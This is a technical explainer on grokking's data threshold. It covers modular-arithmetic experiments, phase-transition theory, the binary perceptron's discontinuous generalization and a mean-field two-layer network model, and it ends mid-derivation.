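# Grokking's data threshold as a first-order phase transition in solvable models

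## The data threshold in grokking and what a phase transition is

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples perfectly but keeps failing on examples it has not seen, then much later, with no new data, starts to get those right as well. Researchers have studied it mostly on small arithmetic tasks, where the late improvement never happens if the number of training examples is below a certain value, called the data threshold. Several models of learning that are simple enough to solve with pen and paper reproduce the threshold, the delay or both, and some papers on these models describe the threshold as a phase transition, like water boiling. In physics, a phase transition is more strictly defined than a steep curve, and the models differ in which kind of transition, if any, they have.

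### Modular addition

The standard task is addition modulo a number p, which means adding a and b, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. With p = 97, 90 and 20 give 13. Both inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so there are p² possible pairs, or 9,409 for p = 97. The network trains on a randomly chosen fraction f of these pairs (the training fraction) and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 14 is next to 13. The network can therefore fit the training pairs by memorizing their answers, which doesn't help with the other pairs, or by finding something equivalent to the rule.

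In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on 20% of the pairs for p = 97. After 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the network's weights), it answered every training pair correctly. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near 20% for thousands more steps, then rose, passing 99% at step 33,000. The grokking delay is the time between fitting and generalizing, here 32,000 steps.

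Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022), using a small transformer. In their best-known run, they trained it on division modulo 97 with half of all pairs. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy took nearly 1,000,000 steps to reach that level. They then varied the amount of training data for another table, the composition of permutations of five objects. Between 25% and 30% of that table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of five to eight over the interval. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. Long delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest that generalized within the allotted steps. With much more data, the two accuracy curves rose nearly together.

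More recently, *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) found a threshold near a quarter of the pairs for modular addition. A one-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 107 generalized with 30% of the pairs and failed with 25%. With 20%, it still failed after 30,000 iterations. The paper then tested distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities as well as from the correct answers. When the other network had already generalized modulo 113, the new one generalized modulo 107 with 25% of the pairs, and even with 20%. The threshold therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Power and colleagues had seen a similar shift with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. It more than halved the data their networks needed compared with most of the other settings they tried.

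Generalization also depends on which examples are in the training set. Since a + b = b + a, a random split often puts a pair in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) still trained on half of the pairs but kept each pair and its mirror image on the same side of the split, and held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. This is less surprising given that a random half of the table contains at least one ordering of about 75% of all sums, while the symmetric half contains only 50%. A random split would reach 50% at f ≈ 0.29, about where Singh and colleagues' transformer was beginning to struggle.

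### Whether, how long, how abruptly

Whether a network ever generalizes, how long it takes and how abrupt the change looks are separate questions, though discussions of grokking often conflate them. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had already separated some of them in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), asking why networks generalize on these tasks at all, why the time needed diverges as the training set shrinks toward a critical size, and under what conditions generalization comes late.

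It is hard to separate whether a model will generalize from how long it will take, because every experiment stops at some point. Singh and colleagues stopped their 20% run at 30,000 iterations. Manir and Rupa trained five one-layer transformers on 20% of the pairs modulo 97, and all five generalized, but none before step 32,000. The comparison is loose because the two set-ups differ in network width, modulus and loss function. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained one-layer transformers for p = 113 on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16% of the pairs. Many of these runs generalized fully, some after staying at middling accuracy for millions of passes over the data. A measured threshold of 25% therefore probably depends partly on how long the experimenters kept training.

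A data threshold can also appear when generalization is barely delayed. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer of about 12,000 parameters on small arithmetic tasks and counted how many random seeds (repeat runs with different random choices) generalized. On a·b + c·d modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, none of ten seeds generalized when trained on about 8% of the inputs, four did at 20%, and all ten did at 30%. Individual runs ended either near chance or near perfect accuracy, with little in between. When the modulus was 8 instead of 10, all ten seeds generalized at 20%. In the training curves Ootani shows, which are for simple addition modulo 10, held-out accuracy trailed training accuracy only briefly.

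Abruptness has two meanings here. The first is how fast held-out accuracy rises within a single run. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that plots of grokking often use a logarithmic time axis, since the delay can span orders of magnitude. Such an axis compresses late events. In Power and colleagues' division run, there was little sign of generalization before step 100,000, and the rise finished near step 1,000,000. The rise took up about nine tenths of the run, but it looks sudden on a logarithmic plot. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) measured steepness separately from delay by fitting the same S-shaped function to the training and held-out curves. In both systems they studied, a linear model and a two-layer network, longer relative delays went with gentler rises.

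The other meaning concerns how fast the end result changes as the training set grows, given unlimited training. Claims about a phase transition at the data threshold refer to this second meaning.

### Order parameters and free energy

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities, a control parameter and an order parameter. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as the temperature of a magnet. The order parameter is a measured quantity that distinguishes the phases, such as the magnetization, which is the average direction of the magnet's atomic spins. For the data threshold, the natural control parameter is the number of training examples. A possible order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the pattern it should learn, which is near zero in a network that has only memorized.

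The free energy F connects the order parameter to the control parameter. In a system of size M (M spins, for example), the probability that the order parameter has the value x is proportional to exp(−M·F(x)), where F(x) depends on both the energy and the number of states with that x. In learning problems, the training error and the weight penalty play the part of the energy. When M is large, the order parameter is almost always near the lowest minimum of F, because the exponential suppresses all other values. A phase transition is a singular change in the position or the depth of that minimum as the control parameter varies smoothly.

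An example that one can solve by hand is

F(x) = x² − u·x⁴ + x⁶,

with x as the order parameter and u as the control parameter. At small u the only minimum is x = 0. To find others, set the derivative to zero:

F′(x) = 2x·(1 − 2u·x² + 3x⁴) = 0.

Apart from x = 0, this requires 3y² − 2u·y + 1 = 0 with y = x², so

y = (u ± √(u² − 3)) / 3.

Real solutions exist only for u ≥ √3 ≈ 1.73. Above that value, the larger root gives a new pair of minima, and the smaller root gives the tops of the barriers between them and x = 0. The new minima appear away from zero, at x ≈ ±0.76, and are at first higher than the old one, with F ≈ 0.19 compared with F(0) = 0.

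These minima become the lowest when their F falls to zero. This requires 1 − u·y + y² = 0, which together with the equation above gives y = 1 and u = 2. As a check, the free energy at u = 2 is y·(1 − y)², which is zero at y = 0 and y = 1 and positive in between. As u passes 2, the favoured state jumps from x = 0 to x = ±1 without passing through the values in between. The transition is first-order because the lowest point of F switches between separate minima.

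Between u = √3 and u = 2 the outer minima are metastable. A system in one of them stays there for a while because it has to cross a barrier to reach the lower minimum at x = 0. The point u = √3, where the metastable minima first appear, is a spinodal. Above u = 2, x = 0 is the metastable state. The waiting time typically grows exponentially with M times the height of the barrier. At u = 2 that height is 4/27 ≈ 0.15, so for M = 100 the exponential factor is already above two million. In the toy example, the x² term always dominates close to zero, so x = 0 remains a local minimum at every u and the barrier shrinks without ever vanishing. Many other systems have a second spinodal, at which the old minimum disappears and the system has to move. Grover's physics lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, describe the full sequence for a system that is cooled and then reheated.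 The disordered phase survives below the transition temperature on cooling, and the ordered phase survives above it on heating, so in the range where both can survive, the state depends on the system's history.

In a continuous transition there is no second minimum to jump to. The standard example is the magnet in David Tong's Cambridge lecture notes *From Spins to Fields*. In an approximation that replaces each spin's neighbours by their average, the minimum at zero magnetization turns into a maximum at the critical temperature T_c, and two new minima move out from it. Just below T_c, their distance from zero is m = √(3(T_c − T)/T). The magnetization is 0.017 at a hundredth of a percent below T_c and 0.17 at one percent below. It rises from zero with infinite slope but without a jump.

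### Why one steep curve does not show a transition

The jump at u = 2 exists only in the thermodynamic limit, where M goes to infinity. At finite M, the average of any quantity is a smooth function of u. For M = 10, the ratio of the probability density at the outer minimum to the density at x = 0 rises from 0.41 at u = 1.9 to 3.0 at u = 2.1, so both states are common on either side of the transition. For M = 1,000, the ratio rises from about 10⁻³⁹ to about 10⁴⁸ over the same range.

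A small system with a first-order transition therefore gives a rounded S-shaped curve, but so can a system with a continuous transition, or one with no transition whose curve is equally steep at every size. We can tell them apart by how the curve changes as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore objects that phase-transition claims in machine learning often rest on steep training curves at a single size. Its own tests over a range of p favour a transition but do not settle its order. Such tests first need a definition of "size" for a network learning arithmetic. It could be the modulus, the width or the input dimension, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that grokking experiments usually have no large-size limit built in.

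Averages over runs need the same care, because an average accuracy of 50% may come from runs that all end near 50%, or from runs of which half end perfect and half at chance. Ootani found something close to the second case. Two competing minima would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed stopping time if the runs generalize suddenly and at widely scattered times.

### Teachers, students and features

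Most of the solvable models are teacher-student models. A known function, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a network, the student, learns from those labels. Because the teacher and the input distribution are known, the test error often reduces to a few numbers. In the simplest case teacher and student are both linear, with weight vectors w* and w, and the d components of each input are independent Gaussian variables of variance 1. The student's average squared error is then |w − w*|² = |w|² + |w*|² − 2w·w*. For a given teacher, this depends only on the overlap w·w* and the length of w, however large d is. This makes it possible to take a thermodynamic limit, in which n and d go to infinity together, at a fixed ratio or under some other fixed rule, and the overlap settles to a definite value that one can calculate. The drawback is that random Gaussian inputs have little in common with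 a table of p² symbol pairs.

A two-layer network computes a sum of aᵢ·φ(wᵢ·x) over its N hidden neurons, where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. If the inner weights wᵢ barely move during training, the quantities φ(wᵢ·x) act as fixed features, and training only finds the best coefficients aᵢ. The hidden layer then affects the result only through its kernel, the average over neurons of φ(wᵢ·x)·φ(wᵢ·x′), which measures how similar the features of two inputs x and x′ are. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training, and certain very wide networks approach it. With squared error and a weight penalty, training the coefficients has a single minimum, so it cannot produce a jump between two competing minima.

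In feature learning, the inner weights move and the kernel adapts to the task. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, distinguish a gradual form, in which the weights of all neurons spread out somewhat along the useful direction, from a discontinuous one, in which some neurons settle at a new minimum that matches the teacher. They compare the discontinuous form to vapour under compression, where each droplet that forms lowers the pressure and so keeps the rest of the vapour from condensing at once. Similarly, each neuron that learns the teacher's feature reduces the remaining error, which weakens the force on the other neurons. This produces a mixed phase, in which only some neurons have the feature.

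### What a model of the threshold has to explain

In a model of the data threshold, the network should fit the training data on both sides of the threshold but generalize only above it, however long training lasts. The model should also correctly predict where the threshold lies, or at least how it moves with the modulus, the weight decay and the choice of pairs. Liu and colleagues, for instance, place it at the smallest training set that determines a suitable internal representation of the numbers. This rule locates the threshold but does not by itself explain why weight decay should shift it.

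A theory should also predict how sharp the transition is, including whether the order parameter jumps or grows continuously from zero in the limit of large systems, and how much the change is smoothed out at the sizes people train. It must also explain the delay before generalization, which a theory of the final state alone cannot do because it doesn't describe change over time. The predicted training time should rise about as steeply near the threshold as Power and colleagues measured, and the delay should almost vanish well above it.

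Dependence on training history is the least explored of these features. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table for p = 113, then cut the training set down and continued training. The networks kept their accuracy unless the reduced set was quite small. Below a critical size, their accuracy on the pairs left out fell to near zero, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They put this size well below the smallest training set on which anyone had seen a fresh network grok. A first-order transition would be expected to produce such a gap, because the memorizing state would be metastable above the critical size. Slow training would also produce a gap if fresh networks would eventually grok on these smaller sets but nobody has trained them long enough.

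## A discontinuous data threshold in the perceptron with binary weights

The oldest solved model with a discontinuous data threshold is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum. Here every weight is either +1 or −1. A teacher with weights w* labels n random inputs, and a student with weights w must reproduce the labels. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, showed by calculation and simulation that the student's error on new inputs can drop abruptly to zero as n grows. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, credit the same finding to Gardner and Derrida and to Györgyi, and prove rigorously that the student makes no errors on new inputs once n exceeds 2.0821·d. A counting argument gives a better figure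 and explains the jump.

### Counting the students that fit

The control parameter is α = n/d, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap R = w·w*/d. The student and teacher agree on a fraction (1 + R)/2 of their weights, so R is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they agree on half.

The overlap R determines the error. Each weight vector defines a plane that separates positive from negative inputs, and two perceptrons disagree only on inputs that lie between their planes. If the inputs have no preferred direction, as with independent Gaussian components, the fraction that lies there is the angle between the weight vectors divided by π. The cosine of this angle is R, so the error is ε(R) = arccos(R)/π, as Biehl explains in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* (2021).

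The number of students at overlap R is the number of ways to flip d(1 − R)/2 of the teacher's weights. For large d this is about exp(d·s(R)), with the entropy

s(R) = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q),

where q = (1 + R)/2 is the share of weights on which student and teacher agree.

A student with error ε gives the right label for one random example with probability 1 − ε, and for all n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The expected number of students at overlap R that fit the whole training set is therefore about

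exp(d·[s(R) + α·ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]).

The entropy is positive and the logarithm is negative. Their sum becomes negative once α exceeds s(R) divided by −ln(1 − ε), the amount by which fitting the data lowers the sum per unit of α. The expected number then shrinks exponentially with d.

| Overlap R | Error ε | Entropy s(R) | Cost −ln(1 − ε) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
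| 0.3 | 0.403 | 0.647 | 0.516 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.562 | 0.405 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.253 | 0.423 | 0.292 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.199 | 0.155 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.68 |

The ratio peaks near R = 0.7, so the last wrong students to disappear are those that misclassify about a quarter of new inputs. Students that don't resemble the teacher at all disappear by α = 1. Students very close to the teacher disappear even earlier, because there are few of them. With d = 1,000, the expected number of wrong students near R = 0.7 is on the order of e⁴³ at α = 1.3 and e⁻⁴⁴ at α = 1.6.

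Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, put the critical value at 1.44797 for inputs that are also ±1. The expected number of wrong students that fit the examples grows exponentially with d below this value, while above it the number shrinks to zero only as 2 raised to a negative multiple of √d. The decay is this slow because students with a single wrong weight have an error of only about 2/(π√d). Even so, for d = 10,000 and α = 1, there are only 10,000 such students, and each has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ of fitting all the examples.

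The same expression gives a free energy of the kind introduced in the previous section, with d as the system size:

F(R) = −s(R) − α·ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

F is zero at R = 1 for every α, because only the teacher has that overlap and it always fits the data. At α = 1 the lowest minimum is at R ≈ 0.5, with F ≈ −0.16. As α grows, this minimum moves towards the teacher and rises, reaching zero at α ≈ 1.448 and R ≈ 0.7. A barrier of height 0.04, with its top near R = 0.97, still separates it from R = 1. The favoured overlap therefore jumps from 0.7 to 1, and the error from 25% to zero, which makes the transition first-order.

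### Why the count gives only an upper bound

The probability that at least one wrong student survives is at most the expected number of wrong survivors. Above α = 1.448, this bound implies that for almost every training set, any student that fits the data is correct, however it was chosen. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues extended this argument to a rigorous bound on the whole learning curve in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*.

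The argument is inconclusive below 1.448, because a large average can come from a few unusual training sets. If one training set in a million left a billion wrong students and all others left none, the average would be 1,000 and the typical number zero. The perceptron shows a milder form of this effect. Two similar students make mostly the same mistakes, so if one fits an example, the other usually does too, and the surviving students come in groups. Physicists call a calculation based on the average number "annealed".

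Describing a typical training set requires averaging the logarithm of the number instead, which gives much less weight to rare, very large values. The replica method of statistical physics does this, but it relies on a mathematical step that has no general justification. Haussler and colleagues report that the method puts the threshold at about 1.245, and that exhaustive computer enumeration for up to 32 weights is consistent with this picture. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives 1.249 and proves the replica formula for a broad class of single-layer models, so the threshold no longer depends on the unproved step.

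A counting argument gives a lower bound on the threshold. There are 2^d possible teachers, and n yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ of them, so α must be at least 1. The true threshold is higher because the student can partly predict the later labels, which therefore supply less than one bit each. At α = 1.249, the labels have supplied an average of 1/1.249, or 0.80, bits each. Barbier and colleagues also studied a rule that reaches the limit of 1. Its output depends on whether the weighted sum lies inside or outside a band around zero whose width makes both labels equally common. Before the transition, the student does no better than guessing, so every label supplies a full bit. The error then falls from 50% to zero at α = 1.

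The annealed estimate for the perceptron is thus about 16% too high, but it predicts the right type of transition. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, compared annealed estimates with the replica theory for several perceptron models and found the estimates very good when the student can represent the teacher exactly. For rules that no student can represent, the estimates generally gave learning curves of the wrong shape.

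### What discrete weights contribute

If the weights can take any real values, with only the length of the weight vector fixed, the error formula stays the same but the entropy changes. Instead of a number of students there is now a volume, and its logarithm per weight is ½·ln(1 − R²) up to a constant. This falls to minus infinity as R approaches 1. Close to the teacher, 1 − R² ≈ π²ε², so the quantity to maximize is approximately

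ln(πε) + α·ln(1 − ε).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/ε = α/(1 − ε), or ε = 1/(1 + α). The error falls smoothly as α grows, and for large α it falls as 1/α, so doubling the data halves it. The exact treatment changes only the prefactor, to about 0.625. Seung and colleagues derived the same kind of power law for smooth networks in general, meaning those with continuous weights and smooth transfer functions.

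With ±1 weights, the entropy near the teacher is close to (π²ε²/4)·(1 + ln(4/(π²ε²))). Apart from the logarithm, it shrinks as ε², while the penalty for fitting the data shrinks only as α·ε. For any positive α, the penalty therefore exceeds the entropy sufficiently close to the teacher, and no other student in that zone fits the data. A student cannot improve gradually across the zone, so the equilibrium has to jump over it. With continuous weights, by contrast, there are always slightly better students next to the current one, and the teacher has zero volume.

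Discreteness in the weights does not always produce a discontinuous threshold. Barbier and colleagues found a smooth learning curve when a fraction of the teacher's weights are exactly zero and the rest are Gaussian, even though the student has to determine whether each weight is zero.

A discontinuous transition does not require discrete weights either. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) found discontinuous drops in error in networks with many hidden units, with both binary and continuous weights, when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. More recently, in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) studied a single-layer model with continuous weights. They replaced the sign of the weighted sum with a square wave, which flips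 between +1 and −1 at regular intervals. The quantum circuit can be simulated classically, and the effect comes from the periodic output alone. Above a frequency of about 1.94 the transition is first-order. At frequency 3 it occurs at α = 3.21, where the overlap jumps from 0.006 to 0.968 and the error drops from almost exactly 50% to 19%. The student does not become perfect, and at large α its error again falls as 0.625/α. A jump in the overlap thus requires only two competing minima, whereas the binary perceptron's jump to exactly zero error depends on the empty zone around the teacher.

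### Solutions that exist but no known algorithm finds

Above α ≈ 1.249, the training data determine the teacher. Finding it by trying all students takes 2^d attempts for d weights, or about 10³⁰ for 100 weights, so a practical method may need more data than this threshold. Computer scientists call a difference between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can find a statistical-to-computational gap.

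The gap is related to metastability. Biehl describes a version of the perceptron in which one can find the metastable range by hand. Training is very noisy, so a student may keep many errors, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the noise level T to compensate. With a = n/(d·T) as the control parameter, the free energy is a·ε(R) − s(R). Its derivative vanishes where

a = π·√(1 − R²)·½·ln((1 + R)/(1 − R)).

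The right-hand side rises from zero at R = 0 to a maximum of 2.08 near R = 0.83, then returns to zero at R = 1. Below a = 2.08 there are two solutions, a free-energy minimum and, closer to the teacher, the top of a barrier. From a ≈ 1.69 on, the minimum has a higher free energy than the teacher, but it disappears only at a = 2.08, the spinodal. Between these two values, a search that starts far from the teacher tends to stay at the imperfect minimum instead of reaching the teacher.

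Without noise, the spinodal is at α ≈ 1.493. Barbier and colleagues point out that replica calculations had located it decades earlier, but without linking it to any algorithm. They showed that it is exactly where generalized approximate message passing begins to succeed. This algorithm keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and repeatedly updates them all from the training examples. In the limit of large d, a simple recursion gives its overlap with the teacher after each round, and the fixed points of this recursion are the stationary points of the free energy. Starting with no information about the teacher, the algorithm moves to the nearest such point. For α below 1.249, that point is the best possible estimate. Between 1.249 and 1.493, it is the metastable state, and the algorithm stops there. Above 1.493, the metastable state no longer exists, and the algorithm reaches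 R = 1.

Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that does better in the range between the two values, and they were inclined to conjecture that none exists, though this remains unproved. An earlier paper they discuss argued that metastable states persist to at least α ≈ 1.628 and speculated that methods based on random sampling would fail below that value. Message passing succeeds at values of α well below it, so the size of the gap depends on the method. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) studies a version of the problem with random constraints.

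The gap in the binary perceptron is only about 20% more data than the minimum. For the band-shaped rule, it runs from 1 to about 1.566. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on that rule, but it learned the rule only approximately and needed far more examples and iterations than message passing. The gap can be much larger in the square-wave perceptron. For frequency 3, the approximate formula of Benatti and colleagues puts the upper spinodal at about α = 40, while the equilibrium threshold is 3.21. An experimenter who trained only with message passing would therefore measure a threshold more than ten times the equilibrium value.

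### How far the comparison with grokking goes

The binary perceptron has a discontinuous data threshold, and students on both sides of it can fit the training data, but it has no grokking delay. Above the threshold, only the teacher fits the data, so a student generalizes as soon as it fits. Training can be extremely slow, but the slow part comes before fitting, because a search stuck in the metastable state still makes mistakes on its training examples. In Power and colleagues' networks, the slow part came after fitting, which requires that solutions that fit the data but generalize badly still exist above the threshold.

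This also explains why the perceptron's equilibrium threshold does not depend on how one chooses among the students that fit the data. In transformers the threshold does depend on the training procedure, since weight decay and distillation both lowered it. When a network can fit the same data in many ways, the result depends on which solution training finds, so counting the solutions is not enough to predict it. The binary perceptron also needs more than one example per weight, while Ootani's transformer, with about 12,000 parameters, generalized in every run with about 3,000 examples. The bound of one example per weight assumes that each weight holds one unknown bit and that each label supplies at most one bit, and neither assumption is true of the transformer.

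The perceptron also differs from Ootani's runs below the threshold. Just before the jump in the annealed calculation, a typical student classifies three quarters of new inputs correctly, compared with half by guessing. Ootani's runs mostly ended near chance or near perfect accuracy. The band-shaped rule matches the runs more closely here, since its student learns nothing before the transition.

Finally, the perceptron has no hidden layer, so it cannot learn a representation. Its overlap R measures the similarity of two sets of weights on inputs with a fixed encoding, whereas a network learning modular addition from arbitrary symbols has to construct useful features. Rubin and colleagues cite papers by Györgyi and by Seung and colleagues among the earlier work on phase transitions in learning. They note that most previous analytic predictions about grokking concerned models with a single trainable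 layer. Their own theory also describes an equilibrium, but of a network with two trainable layers, where the overlap with the teacher can differ between neurons.

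## Mean-field theory of a two-layer network with a cubic teacher

Each hidden neuron has its own overlap with the teacher, so some neurons can align with the teacher's direction while others do not. The theory of Rubin and colleagues, which appeared online in October 2023 and at ICLR in 2024, predicts when this happens. They applied it to modular addition and to a simpler problem in which the teacher labels random inputs with a cubic function. The simpler problem makes it easier to see how the method works and where it uses approximations.

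Each input x has d independent Gaussian components of variance 1. The teacher has a weight vector w* of length 1, and its label depends only on z = w*·x:

y = z + ε·(z³ − 3z).

The combination z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z, so a student can learn the linear part without the cubic part. In the main experiments ε = −0.3, which gives y = 1.9z − 0.3z³, a curve that rises through zero and then bends back. The student is

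f(x) = Σ aᵢ·erf(wᵢ·x),

a sum over N hidden neurons, where erf is an S-shaped function that levels off at ±1. Training adjusts both the inner weights wᵢ and the output weights aᵢ. The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w·w* of a single neuron.

### From noisy training to a single neuron

Each training step moves the weights downhill on the squared error plus a weight penalty, then adds a small random kick. Physicists call this Langevin training. The kicks keep the weights moving forever, but after long enough the probability of finding them in any given configuration stops changing. It is then proportional to

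exp(−Σ(f(x) − y(x))²/(2σ²)) · P₀(weights),

where the sum runs over the n training examples and σ² is the strength of the noise. P₀ is the Gaussian distribution that the weights would have without any data. It gives each inner weight a variance of σ_w²/d and each output weight a variance of σ_a²/N.

The same expression follows from Bayes' rule, with P₀ as the prior and the exponential as the probability of the labels if each carried a random error of variance σ². The labels in this problem contain no errors, but noisy training leads to the same final distribution as Bayesian inference that assumes they do. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive this equivalence and note that it lets researchers test a Bayesian calculation by training networks. The calculation describes only the state after unlimited training, so it doesn't predict how long training takes.

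For this student, the kernel of the hidden layer is Q(x, x′) = σ_a²·⟨erf(w·x)·erf(w·x′)⟩, where the brackets denote an average over neurons. If N goes to infinity while n stays fixed, the terms that hold the kernel at its prior value grow with N, but the terms from the data do not. As Helias and colleagues explain, the kernel then takes the value it has for random weights, whatever the labels are, so the network is in the kernel regime. If n grows in proportion to N, the data can change the kernel. In a linear network, each entry of the kernel changes only by order 1/N, but the changes follow the pattern of the labels and add up over n examples to an effect of order 1.

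Rubin and colleagues strengthen this effect by making the output weights very small. They set σ_a² = 8/N, so each output weight has a prior variance of only 8/N². Under this choice, called mean-field scaling, the inner weights have to adapt more for the network to fit its labels. When N is large, the two layers also influence each other only through averages, a simplification that Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel had worked out earlier. Every neuron then has the same independent probability distribution, proportional to exp(−S(w)), with the action

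S(w) = d·|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/(2N))·[Σ t(x)·erf(w·x)]².

Here t(x) = (y(x) − f̄(x))/σ², where f̄ is the output averaged over trained networks. The first term makes long weight vectors unlikely. The bracket measures how closely the neuron's output follows the network's remaining error, so weights that could help reduce this error are more likely. The bracket is squared because the output weight can have either sign.

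The action depends on the error, which is not known in advance. The distribution of w determines the kernel, and the kernel determines the average prediction through f̄ = Q(Q + σ²I)⁻¹y, where Q is now the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. The prediction determines the error, which enters the action and changes the distribution of w. A solution is a distribution of w that these steps leave unchanged. This method is called the adaptive-kernel approach because the kernel adjusts to the labels instead of staying at its prior value.

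### The free energy of the overlap

For the cubic teacher, Rubin and colleagues reduce the loop to a few numbers. They replace the sum over the n training inputs by n times the average over all possible inputs, which they call the continuum approximation. The remaining error then has only two components,

y − f̄ = b·z + c·(z³ − 3z),

with b = 1 and c = ε if the student has learned nothing. In high dimensions, the part of w perpendicular to w* has a squared length very close to σ_w², which leaves Φ as the only variable. Its probability is proportional to exp(−d·F(Φ)), with the free energy

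F(Φ) = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)·(Φ²/D)·(b − 2c·Φ²/D)²,

where D = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ² and

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

Rubin and colleagues call u the effective interaction. It measures how strongly the remaining error acts on a neuron. The input dimension d is the system size, so the transition becomes sharp as d goes to infinity.

The experiments use σ_w² = 1/2. With s = Φ²/(1 + Φ²), which runs from 0 to 1, the free energy becomes

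F = s/(1 − s) − (u/π)·s·(b − c·s)².

It is zero at s = 0. A second minimum reaches the same depth when the largest value of (1 − s)·(b − c·s)² equals π/u. For negative c with |c| > b/2, elementary calculus puts that maximum at s = (2|c| − b)/(3|c|), which gives

u_c = 27π·|c| / (4·(b + |c|)³).

Before the transition the student has learned essentially nothing of the cubic part, so c = −0.3. The value of b comes from the loop. Near Φ = 0 the free energy is A·Φ² with A = 1 − u·b²/π, so the overlaps have variance 1/(2dA). The kernel eigenvalue for the linear part of the target is then λ = σ_a²/(πdA), and the remaining error is b = 1/(1 + nλ/σ²). For N = 700, d = 150, n = 3,000 and σ² = 0.18, solving the two equations for A and b gives A ≈ 0.17 and b ≈ 0.294. The formula then gives u_c ≈ 30.4, close to the 30.2 that Rubin and colleagues report. The new minima appear at Φ ≈ ±0.72, whereas Rubin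 and colleagues put them at "roughly" ±1.

The second minimum exists because of the cubic part of the teacher. For a purely linear teacher, c = 0 and F = s/(1 − s) − (u·b²/π)·s. Its only minimum is at zero as long as u·b²/π is below 1, and above that value the minimum would move outwards continuously. With a cubic part, a neuron with a small overlap can reduce only the linear error, because it operates where erf is almost linear, but a neuron with a large overlap reaches the range where erf levels off. Its curve then bends in the same direction as the teacher's, so it reduces both the linear and the cubic error.

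### Why only some of the neurons switch

The theory has three phases, which differ in which minima the neurons occupy. Below u_c all neurons are near Φ = 0, with Gaussian fluctuations. Rubin and colleagues call this Gaussian feature learning, because the data already affect the weights. At the threshold computed above, the variance of the overlaps is 1/A ≈ 6 times its prior value, whereas in the kernel regime it would be unchanged. In the mixed phase above u_c, some neurons are near zero and others are near one of the outer minima. In the fully specialized phase, all neurons are near the outer minima.

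A mixed phase exists because the depth of the outer minima depends on the error, which in turn depends on the neurons. Neurons can therefore divide between the two kinds of minimum, whereas in the binary perceptron the whole system moved to the lower one. At n = 3,000 and σ² = 0.15, slightly beyond the transition, the error would be large enough to make the outer minima the lowest if every neuron stayed near zero. If every neuron moved out, the network would reduce the error so much that the pull on each neuron would be about 300 times weaker than needed to keep it there. In the only consistent state, both kinds of minimum are equally deep. Solving the equations of Rubin and colleagues for this case puts about 1.5% of the neurons at the outer minima, or ten or eleven out of 700. In this state the network has learned only about 6% of the cubic part.

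This closely resembles the condensation of compressed vapour. Condensation stops partway only because the volume is fixed; at constant pressure, all of the vapour would turn to liquid. The specialized neurons correspond to the droplets, and the remaining error corresponds to the pressure. Adding data is like pushing in a piston, which produces more droplets at nearly the same pressure. Unlike droplets, the specialized neurons have no location, because neurons interact only through the average error.

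A neuron that specializes jumps from an overlap near 0 to one near 0.7, but the share of neurons that have jumped grows continuously from zero at u_c. In the limit of large systems, the network's average output therefore has a kink at the threshold but no jump, so the test error changes continuously. In the binary perceptron, the test error drops abruptly from 25% to zero. An experimenter who measured only test accuracy could mistake the cubic model's transition for a continuous one. The distribution of overlaps distinguishes the two, because a first-order transition produces separate peaks.

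For the cubic teacher, the formulas are valid only up to the transition and slightly beyond it, so they cannot be used to find where the fully specialized phase starts. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues calculated both boundaries.

### The data threshold and the noise

Setting u = u_c and solving for n gives the data threshold:

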